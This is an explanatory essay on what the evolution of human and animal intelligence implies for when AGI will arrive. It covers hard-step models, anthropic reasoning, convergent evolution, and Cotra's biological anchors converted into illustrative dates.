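# What the evolution of human intelligence says about when AGI will arrive

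## What is the evolutionary argument about AGI timelines?

In the evolutionary argument about AGI timelines, forecasters use the history of animal and human cognition to estimate when machines will match human cognition. They start with the dates when nervous systems, primates, stone tools and other landmarks first appeared. They take the length of each interval as a sign of how hard the step was, then ask which steps machine learning has yet to complete. They turn to evolution because it is the only process so far that has produced a human-level general intelligence. Some conclude that AGI is near and others that it is far, often from the same dates.

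### Definitions

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions differ somewhat. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) use "human-level" AI to mean systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They doubt that any machine will be exactly at the human level in every domain, since software already outperforms people in many. A machine that met their definition would probably be far better than people at some tasks and only about as good as people at its weakest ones.

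An AGI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will first exist, usually given as a probability distribution. A forecaster might put 10 percent on a date before 2030, 50 percent on a date before 2045, and some probability on never. Some forecasts are about transformative AI instead, which is defined by the size of its effect on the world. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on when transformative AI will arrive. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she focused on transformative AI mainly because impact is easier to define exactly than a level of intelligence.

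Natural selection produced human brains. Individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and variants that lead to more offspring become common. Over many generations this amounts to a search through possible bodies and brains, but one without foresight. Chance aside, a change spreads only if it helps its carriers reproduce at the time. Selection therefore cannot preserve a harmful intermediate stage for the sake of a later gain, and it can leave a lineage stuck with a design that every small change would make worse. In *Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett (2021) contrasts evolution, which can only tinker from one generation to the next, with wiring a house for electricity, where the builder can plan many alterations in advance.

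A language model learns differently. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn a text into a prediction. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text, and the network assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. The program compares this prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can write fluent text and has learned much of the knowledge that helps predict it. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

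The histories of human intelligence and AI both have two layers, an outer search that selects a design and an inner learner that the search produces. In biology, natural selection is the outer search and the brain is the inner learner. In AI, researchers carry out the outer search by trying network designs, data and training methods and keeping what works. The model is the inner learner, though writers disagree over whether its pretraining corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime of learning.

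### The chronology

The starting date is the least certain. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* puts the first multicellular animals more than 600 million years ago and the first neural systems probably in the late Ediacaran, which ended about 539 million years ago. *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* defends the same period because nobody has found convincing earlier fossils of the modern animal groups. Molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between living species to estimate when lineages separated, point to a time before 635 million years ago. If they are right, and if nervous systems evolved only once, animals had nervous systems for tens of millions of years without leaving any fossil trace. *Moving and sensing without input and output* treats the date as contested for this reason. The dispute matters little for the evolutionary argument,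 because another hundred million years at the beginning would only make the human share of the timeline slightly smaller.

Vertebrates appeared a little over 500 million years ago. Bennett offers a model, as a first approximation, of what brains gained early on. The first animals with a left and a right side could steer towards good stimuli and away from bad ones. Early vertebrates could learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The first mammals, on his account, could also play out actions in their heads before taking them. Primates followed about 66 million years ago.

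*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. Species on the human side of that split are called hominins. The oldest proposed hominin fossil, a skull of *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad, is about 7 million years old. A hominin cannot be older than the split, so either the genetic estimate is too recent, the skull is younger than it seems, or the animal was not a hominin.

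*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists brain volumes by species, measured from the inside of fossil skulls. *Sahelanthropus* had about 365 millilitres, less than the 405 of an average chimpanzee. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived between 3.9 and 3.0 million years ago, averaged 446. The averages rise to 959 for *Homo erectus*, 1,227 for *Homo heidelbergensis*, 1,415 for Neanderthals and 1,499 for *Homo sapiens* in the last ice ages. Living people average 1,330, so brain volume has fallen since then. Part of the early growth came with larger bodies. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brain size increased more independently of body weight only in the last 500,000 years.

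The first stone tools did not coincide with any of this growth. They were made before about 2.8 million years ago by one or more species of australopith, the small-brained hominins to which *afarensis* belongs. No living great ape makes stone tools in the wild. Tattersall and colleagues consider making them arguably the most consequential cognitive innovation in human evolution, yet they find no increase in australopith brain size when it began or afterward. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, and writing a little more than 5,000 years ago.

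The table sets these dates against a history of nervous systems that begins, for the sake of a round number, 550 million years ago.

| Event | Years ago (approximate) | Share of nervous-system history since then |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 550 million (contested) | 100% |
| First vertebrates | 510 million | 93% |
| First primates | 66 million | 12% |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 1.1% |
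| First stone tools | at least 2.8 million | 0.5% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.05% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 0.001% |

### From dates to a forecast

The usual argument is that the longer evolution took to make a step toward human intelligence, the harder that step is. To get a timeline from this rule, a forecaster also has to judge which steps machines have already taken.

The bottom half of the table supports a short timeline. The change from an ape's mind to one capable of mathematics took about 1 percent of the history of nervous systems, and the most obvious change in the skull over that time is its size. If time measures difficulty, 99 percent of the work was done once apes existed, and a research field that could build something with the general competence of an ape would be close to AGI. Taken literally, the ratio gives an implausibly exact answer. If AI research, which began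 as a field in 1956, had reached the level of an ape in 2026, the first 99 percent would have taken seventy years and the rest would take about nine more months. The argument doesn't depend on that figure, only on the last step being small compared with the earlier ones.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reached the opposite conclusion by the same rule. He was a roboticist arguing against the dominant AI of the time, which stored knowledge as symbols and reasoned over them. He pointed out that evolution took 3.5 billion years to develop sensing, moving and surviving, while expert knowledge is only a few thousand years old, a ratio of 700,000 to 1 if we take 5,000 years for expert knowledge. He concluded that the hard part of intelligence is mobility, vision and action in a changing environment, and that a program that solves formal problems has made little progress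 towards it. Anyone who accepts this, and thinks that machines still lack those abilities, should expect AGI to take a long time. *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, a Science in Public press release about work by Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein, makes a similar argument. They count five fundamentally different types of brain after a billion years of evolution, and the release concludes that AI has a long way to go before it can join the list.

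The disagreement is largely about how far machines have come in the evolutionary sequence. The short timeline assumes that they have, or will soon have, most of an ape's abilities, while the long one assumes that they don't. The question is hard to answer because AI has not followed the biological order. Language came last in evolution, but language models learned to write without first learning to control a body.

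A related argument is that since an unguided process produced human intelligence, engineers with a plan can produce it too. This argument does not use the intervals.

### The three premises

The inference from dates to a forecast needs three premises:

1. Elapsed time measures difficulty.
2. The history of life on Earth is typical of planets with life.
3. What is hard for natural selection is hard for engineers, and what is easy for selection is easy for engineers.

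Premise 1 would be safe if evolution had steadily selected for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to think it did not. A better brain uses more energy and slows maturation, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefit of smarter behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from a greater capacity to learn. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. A hundred million years without much cognitive progress may therefore reflect a lack of selection for intelligence rather than the difficulty of evolving it.

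Even within the human lineage, brain growth was intermittent. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, sorted hominin skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found two periods of directional growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. A long period of relative stasis preceded each. Together, the growth periods lasted about 1.2 million years, a fifth of the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees. Nothing in the premise determines which of these two figures a forecaster should use, and the choice changes the apparent difficulty of the step by a factor of five.

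Years are also a poor measure of how many trials evolution had. At 25 years per generation, 6 million years contain 240,000 generations, which an animal that breeds every year would get through in 240,000 years. If difficulty depends on how many generations selection needed, the step from ape to human looks even easier. But a late step can be quick because earlier ones prepared for it. Bennett compares this to television, which engineers could bring into homes that already had electricity. At best, the time between ape and human measures how hard it was to get from one to the other, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to build AGI without first having the equivalent of an ape.

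Premise 2 concerns how far we can generalize from Earth's history alone. If intelligence usually takes ten times as long to evolve, or never appears on most planets with life, then the intervals in the table come from a lucky planet, and a short interval is weak evidence that a step was easy. We cannot settle whether Earth was lucky just by noting that humans evolved here, because observers always find themselves on a planet where observers evolved, however rare such planets are. This is called an observation selection effect.

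Premise 3 applies the conclusion about biology to engineering, and it contains two claims. The argument for a long timeline depends on the claim that what is hard for selection is also hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom's counterexample is the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. Molecular evolution may account for a large part of all the selection in Earth's history, and AI developers can skip its results because their machines run on electricity. Engineers can also arrange a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests, which need not occur in nature, and so avoid some of the dead ends in which a lineage gets stuck.

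An argument for a short timeline needs the converse, that what is easy for selection is easy for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as an essential assumption that the evolutionary record cannot support. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as AI researchers' record of solving problems of comparable difficulty. Neither claim implies the other. For example, enlarging an ape's brain may have been easy for selection, but engineers may still find the same step hard if they have not yet built anything that gains as much from enlargement.

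## Does the fact that evolution produced intelligence show that engineers soon can?

The argument that engineers can repeat what unguided evolution achieved goes back at least to the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared the problem with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, human flight had far surpassed theirs. Moravec inferred that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly hard. He regarded technology as a faster form of evolution, since inventors also try many possibilities and keep the best, but can predict how some trials will turn out and borrow from one another.

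In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more compact form, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. In outline:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical means and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do this, people can probably build human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably build human-level AI before long.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which Shulman and Bostrom break into three claims: producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution; what is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers; and engineers will before long do what is not extremely hard for them. They are willing to grant the third claim. The second claim still needs evidence from outside biology, and they add that too much confidence in engineers makes the argument redundant. If AI researchers can solve problems that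 defeat evolution's blind search, it hardly matters whether that search could produce intelligence. Most of their paper is about the first claim.

### Possibility and dates

Human brains prove that matter can be arranged to think at a human level. One example is enough to prove this, even if it was a fluke. Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible therefore has to name something that brains have and no machine could have.

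Evolution's example shows that intelligence is possible, but it isn't enough to predict when engineers will build it. Birds were as good a proof that flight was possible in 1500 as in 1900, but engines were much better in 1900. Moravec himself remarked that flight is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for the weight, and he based his AI forecast on computing speed, which he saw as the equivalent for AI. He estimated that the computers of his day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", but computers had not reached it by the end of the 1980s.

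*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a sceptical reply filed under the initials JMC, presumably those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The commenter saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would be enough for human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times as powerful. He also thought that the computers of 1976 might reach it if someone programmed them well enough. He shared Moravec's general optimism, but they disagreed about whether AI lacked speed or ideas, which the existence of brains could not settle.

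Shulman argues in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that knowing evolution can produce a feature gives an upper bound on how hard the feature is to produce. This is a stronger claim than that the feature is possible, but it doesn't give a date. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the difficulty for engineers should be well below the bound. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for people. But to use the bound, we need to know how much searching evolution had to do, and we may not be able to infer that from one success on one planet.

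### The observation selection effect

Shulman accepts that an engineer can infer from bats that sonar is about as difficult as one would expect of something that evolved in 4 billion years on an ordinary planet with life. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet. The same inference fails for human intelligence. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe them, so we would find it on ours however hard it was to evolve. This is called an observation selection effect.

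Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme cases, which they call Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

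If Hard Intelligence is true, the upper bound is useless, because the search that produced humans covered an enormous number of planets, nearly all of which never produced intelligence, rather than one planet over a few billion years. Engineers who had to do even a tiny fraction of that search would never finish. Human brains would still prove that intelligence is possible, however lucky their evolution was, but there would no longer be the usual reason for thinking that the search was short.

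### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

How much we can infer from the existence of humans about how hard it is to evolve them depends on a dispute in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows all this and then learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

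Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if she were randomly selected from a reference class of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only 1 percent are. If she learns that she is in one of those ten rooms, that result is a hundred times more probable on heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

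The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, her existence should make her favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails results in a hundred times as many people as heads, so before she learns her room number she should think tails a hundred times more likely. Learning the number exactly cancels this advantage, so she ends at even odds.

The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about evolution when we replace the rooms with planets. Suppose that intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life or one in a million, that the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and that the universe is large enough to contain some intelligent beings either way. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so our existence leaves the odds even.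 Under SIA, our existence makes the odds 100,000 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis, because that hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many beings like us.

SIA therefore supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but it does so suspiciously easily. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, it favors the claim by a factor of 10^1000, which no realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh. SIA also has other consequences that many people reject. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying SIA, become certain that we live in one.

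Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA may fit best with an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence arises fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years. SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution because humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually arose early, there would be fewer late civilizations like ours. A forecaster who accepts all of this can conclude that intelligence usually evolves on a planet within a few billion years, but that does not give a date for AGI.

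Under SSA, we can learn something from the timing of evolutionary steps and the abilities of animals outside our ancestry, but nothing from facts that every civilization must observe about its own ancestry.

### The hard-step model

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the argument from timing in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe his reasoning before criticizing it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter compared the age of the Earth, roughly 5 billion years, with the Sun's stable lifetime of about 10 billion. He assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the physics of stars, so it would be a coincidence if the typical time needed to evolve intelligent observers were close to the Sun's lifetime. If that time were far shorter, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it is far longer,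 which would mean that most planets run out of time, the few that succeed usually do so after much of their time has passed, and observers like us are very rare.

He attributed the rarity to hard steps, transitions so improbable that each would usually not happen within a planet's habitable lifetime. There can be any number of easy steps, because they happen more or less on schedule. In the simplest version of the model, the hard steps must occur in a fixed order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete.

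On planets that complete all *n* hard steps within a habitable window of length *T*, the completion dates are distributed almost exactly like *n* dates picked at random from the window and put in order. These dates divide the window into *n* + 1 intervals with the same average length, so each step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the same average time remains after the last one. The probability that at least *L* years are left is (1 − *L*/*T*)^*n*, since all *n* dates have to fall in the first *T* − *L* years.

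Suppose the Earth has existed for 4.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left before the ageing Sun makes it uninhabitable. Then *T* is 5.6 billion years.

| Number of hard steps | Expected time left after the last | Chance that at least 1.1 billion years are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 billion years | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 42% |
| 7 | 700 million years | 22% |
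| 20 | 270 million years | 1.3% |
| 100 | 55 million years | about 3 in 10 billion |

Four steps fit the remaining time best on average, although one or seven would not be surprising. Watson (2008) also gives four as a best guess. Carter first proposed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to remain habitable for as long as the Sun stayed stable. He later revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Shulman allows anything from zero to seven.

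We can learn much less from the model about how hard each step was. Hanson (1998) found in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that, among successes, hard steps take similar amounts of time whatever their difficulty. In his illustration, quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among people who succeed, the two easy locks take about their usual times, but the three hard ones take around a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones.

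For this reason, the early appearance of life on Earth is poor evidence that life starts easily. The model is equally compatible with a step that takes 10 billion years on average and one that takes trillions. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues analysed when four transitions occurred: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They concluded that the expected times for these transitions probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

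### Hard steps since the first nervous systems

Hard steps in the history of brains matter most for AI. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was completed about now, with the arrival of humans. The other four then fall at random in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them falls within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.5 percent. The chance is about 6 percent for the 66 million years since the first primates, and about 41 percent for the 550 million years since the first nervous systems.

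The timing is strong evidence against two or more hard steps between ape and human, and fairly strong evidence against two or more since the first primates. It is also evidence against brain evolution having been a long series of lucky accidents, since dozens of hard steps would have left almost no habitable time after the last one. Two hard steps since the first nervous systems remain quite possible.

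A single hard step near the end is more difficult to rule out. If it could begin only once there were apes, finishing it in 6 million years would be surprising, because hard steps should take about a billion years each even on lucky planets. But if many kinds of animal had a tiny chance of taking it over hundreds of millions of years, then the wait was long, and the lineage that succeeded happened to be an ape. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes what such a step might look like. An easy part of intelligence, which ordinary selection can improve, first evolves alongside a crude version of a hard part. A good version of the hard part then appears by extraordinary luck, and ordinary selection builds on the combination. We would then expect to find clever animals for a long time, followed by rapid progress in one lineage, which is much like what we see in the fossil record.

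Two complications weaken even the bound on the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom describe one, a dead end that can't be detected from the timing of evolutionary steps. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare type can be extended to human-level intelligence, and whichever type comes first occupies the available niches. On most planets, progress toward human-level intelligence would stop permanently. On the few with the right type, it would continue at an ordinary pace, so their inhabitants would see no sign that their ancestors were lucky.

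The other complication is extinction. The simple model treats a hard step as permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every lineage that has taken it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added such extinctions to Carter's model. If catastrophes are worse for complex life than for simple life, hard steps on successful planets tend to fall closer to the present, because a planet that takes a fragile step early has more time to lose it. They suggest that the growth in biological complexity over the past 500 million years could include improbable transitions that earlier authors missed, in which case the percentages above are too low.

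### The case against hard steps

In a reassessment published in its final form in 2025, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They start from the five candidates that others propose most often: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These came at fairly even intervals, averaging 0.84 billion years, as the model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

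They give two other explanations for an event that seems to have happened only once. The first lineage to make an innovation may fill the niche and prevent others from repeating it, as humans may have done to other hominins. Or an innovation may have happened several times, but all but one of the resulting lineages died out and left no recognizable fossils. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had captured a photosynthetic bacterium only once, in the event that led to algae and plants, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently made a similar capture only about 90 to 140 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

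Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because the Earth could not support them earlier. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of the Earth's history had passed. Carter had rejected the possibility that observers evolve easily because he could think of no reason for a long delay, but the late rise of oxygen provides one. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model. Their alternative also requires that oxygen was likely to rise on a planet like ours, which they say is still unknown. As a test, they propose that astronomers check whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, as they should be if there were no hard steps.

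The reassessment removes a reason for pessimism about AI, but it does not show that intelligence evolves easily. It also strengthens the limit on recent hard steps. Steps that required modern oxygen levels could begin only 400 million years ago, and perhaps 1.1 billion years remain, so *T* for these steps is only 1.5 billion years. The chance of completing them within the first 400 million years is 27 percent for one hard step, 7 percent for two and 2 percent for three. The rise of oxygen may also have been lucky, but engineers do not need that luck to build AI.

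### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, gives evidence that the selection effect cannot easily explain away. Human observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), octopus intelligence is therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, just as the separate evolution of sonar in bats and dolphins is evidence about how easily sonar evolves.

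Shulman and Bostrom give three main cases of intelligence evolving separately from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our lineage about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test by recognizing their own reflections. Moravec had relied on the same animals in the 1970s. He described a film of an octopus that failed to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, retreated several times to its den, then came out, gripped the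 bowl and pulled out the cork.

Evolution seems not to have needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use. But similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and some of those mechanisms may be hard to develop into general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. If the octopus brain is limited in the same way, we can learn little about AGI from how easily it evolved.

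Work on birds and mammals partly answers this worry. According to reporting quoted by Mind Matters (2025), studies published in *Science* in February 2025 gave the best evidence so far that birds and mammals evolved the neural pathways behind their intelligence separately, rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor, and arrived at surprisingly similar circuits. Reporting quoted by DeLong adds that the mammalian neocortex and its counterpart in birds, the dorsal ventricular ridge, develop at different times, in different orders and in different parts of the brain. If evolution produced much the same circuit twice by different routes, the circuit is unlikely to be a fluke. This kind of intelligence does not seem to require a large brain either, since a bird with a 10-gram brain can apparently do much of what a chimpanzee does with a 400-gram one.

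The opposing reply is that the improbable step may have happened earlier, in the common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and animals with eyes share regulatory genes such as *PAX6*. Their common ancestor already had both. If opsins were extremely unlikely to evolve, we couldn't tell that from the repeated evolution of eyes. Some obscure feature of the first nervous systems may likewise have made all later intelligence possible.

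The bird studies cannot rule this out, because the common ancestor of birds and mammals was already a vertebrate with a brain. The ancestor we share with octopuses lived much earlier and had hardly any brain, but it already had neurons. Octopuses' cognitive structures also look nothing like ours, so they are weaker evidence that the same design is easy to find.

No other living animal has human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution cannot show that the last steps to it were easy. But the lack of a second example is not strong evidence that they were hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent a second from following, and every other hominin is extinct. Most civilizations might then be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves readily.

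### Luck that engineers do not need

Even if the Earth was extraordinarily lucky, the luck may have come at steps that AI researchers can skip. Shulman makes this point about early hard steps. AGI developers don't have to design multicellularity, because we already have computers. The same goes for the origin of life, photosynthesis and complex cells. Together with multicellular animals, these make up four of the five candidate hard steps that Mills and colleagues discuss, and all four came before the first brains. If they explain why intelligence is rare, humans could be alone in the galaxy and AGI could still be fairly easy to build.

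Early nervous systems are a less clear case. Researchers have built computational models of single neurons that predict their behaviour well, although Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models may miss something subtle that matters. Shulman adds that, unlike evolution, engineers can dissect animals and study what evolution produced. If the lucky feature was a way of connecting neurons that could scale up from a worm's brain to a human one, crows and mice have it too. How much this helps depends on whether neuroscientists can recognize the feature, or whether AI researchers find another design that scales as well.

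A hard step between clever animals and humans would weaken the argument more than an earlier one would, because engineers could match a crow or an octopus and still have the improbable part ahead of them. The timing of evolution allows for one such step, and convergent evolution cannot rule it out. The best remaining evidence against it is anatomical, since a change that mainly enlarged an existing brain is unlikely to have been a one-in-a-trillion accident.

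## How much computation did evolution use, and what date does that imply?

Shulman's upper bound is useful for a timeline only if someone can measure how much searching evolution did. To measure it, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how many arithmetic operations all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed. She called the total the evolution anchor and used it as one guide to how much computation training a transformative model would take. Her unit, the FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and AI developers also use it to measure the computation used in training.

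### Counting the worms

Cotra multiplied three numbers:

1. The time since the first neurons. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she used the date when animals separated from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.
2. The number of animals alive at once. She used nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Estimates of their present population run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21.
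3. The computation each animal performs. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra assumed 10,000 FLOP per second.

Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Cotra at one point writes of a billion years instead of 600 million, but using a billion without rounding would only triple the total.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's estimate as 10^45, and the *Moore's Law* page of a wiki about his blog gives it as 10^43. The right figure is 10^41, because Cotra's own factors multiply to that total and she states it repeatedly.

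Nematode worms account for most of the total because they are so numerous and have existed for so long. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 100 billion times as much as a worm, but there are more than 100 billion worms for every person. The 7 billion people in her calculation perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the worms. But *Homo sapiens* is only 300,000 years old, and even if 7 billion people had been alive throughout that time, they would have contributed less than 0.1 percent of the total.

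The anchor counts worms that were nobody's ancestors because the computation a search uses includes its failures, and natural selection works through failures. But Cotra points out that the size of a population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, and it was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Twice as many worms in the soil would double the anchor without making intelligence any harder to evolve.

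If the evolution anchor is right, engineers' methods are only about as efficient as natural selection, and training a transformative model would take about as much computation as rerunning evolution from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Cotra gives this hypothesis a 10 percent probability, and gives another 10 percent to engineers needing even more computation. That leaves a 90 percent chance that something like 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* therefore treats the anchor as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* calls it very conservative, because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection.

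### The other anchors

Cotra's genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched over compact genomes, which then built large brains. She assumed a model would need only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and that each example it learned from would last between 1 and 32 years. This gives a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, the 32 or so years a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which brought the median to 10^28 FLOP.

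She gives most of the weight to her other three anchors. They assume a model somewhat larger than a human brain and estimate how much training it would need by extrapolating from existing neural networks. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback. The short horizon is seconds or minutes, the medium one is typically hours, and the long one is around a year.

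### From computation to dates

To turn an anchor into a date, we need a starting point and a growth rate. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The evolution anchor is about 17.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger.

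The growth rate has to include better software as well as more hardware. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, the same hardware provides twice as much effective compute.

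If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the gap closes in 17.5 / log10(*g*) years. Alexander says that Cotra, and later Tom Davidson in an updated version of her model, expected *g* to be 3.6, while data from the research institute Epoch AI imply 10.7. The gap closes in about 32 years (around 2052) at 3.6 and in about 17 years (2037) at 10.7. The table shows the same calculation for all six anchors.

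| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's probability | Years from 2020 at 3.6× | Years from 2020 at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 8 | 4 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 13 | 7 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 20 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 26 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 32 | 17 |

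These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Even the growth rate that Cotra and Davidson expected is uncertain. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which puts newer data into Davidson's model, gives about 2.5 times a year for the original model and 12 times a year for the update. At 2.5 times a year, growth from 2020 would take 44 years to reach the evolution anchor. Cotra's headline forecast also fits growth slower than 3.6 times a year. She put half of her probability at or below roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and her median date was in the early 2050s, which together imply average growth of a little over 2 times a year.

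The 10.7-fold annual growth combines two trends, a 3.6-fold increase in physical computation and a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms each year, and neither has to last. Seventeen years at these rates would require about 3 billion times as much physical computation as GPT-3 used, and algorithms more than 100 million times as efficient. Physical computation has grown because companies spent more, chips became cheaper and training runs became longer. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and developers will not wait decades for a single run to finish. Nobody knows whether such large gains in algorithmic efficiency are possible.

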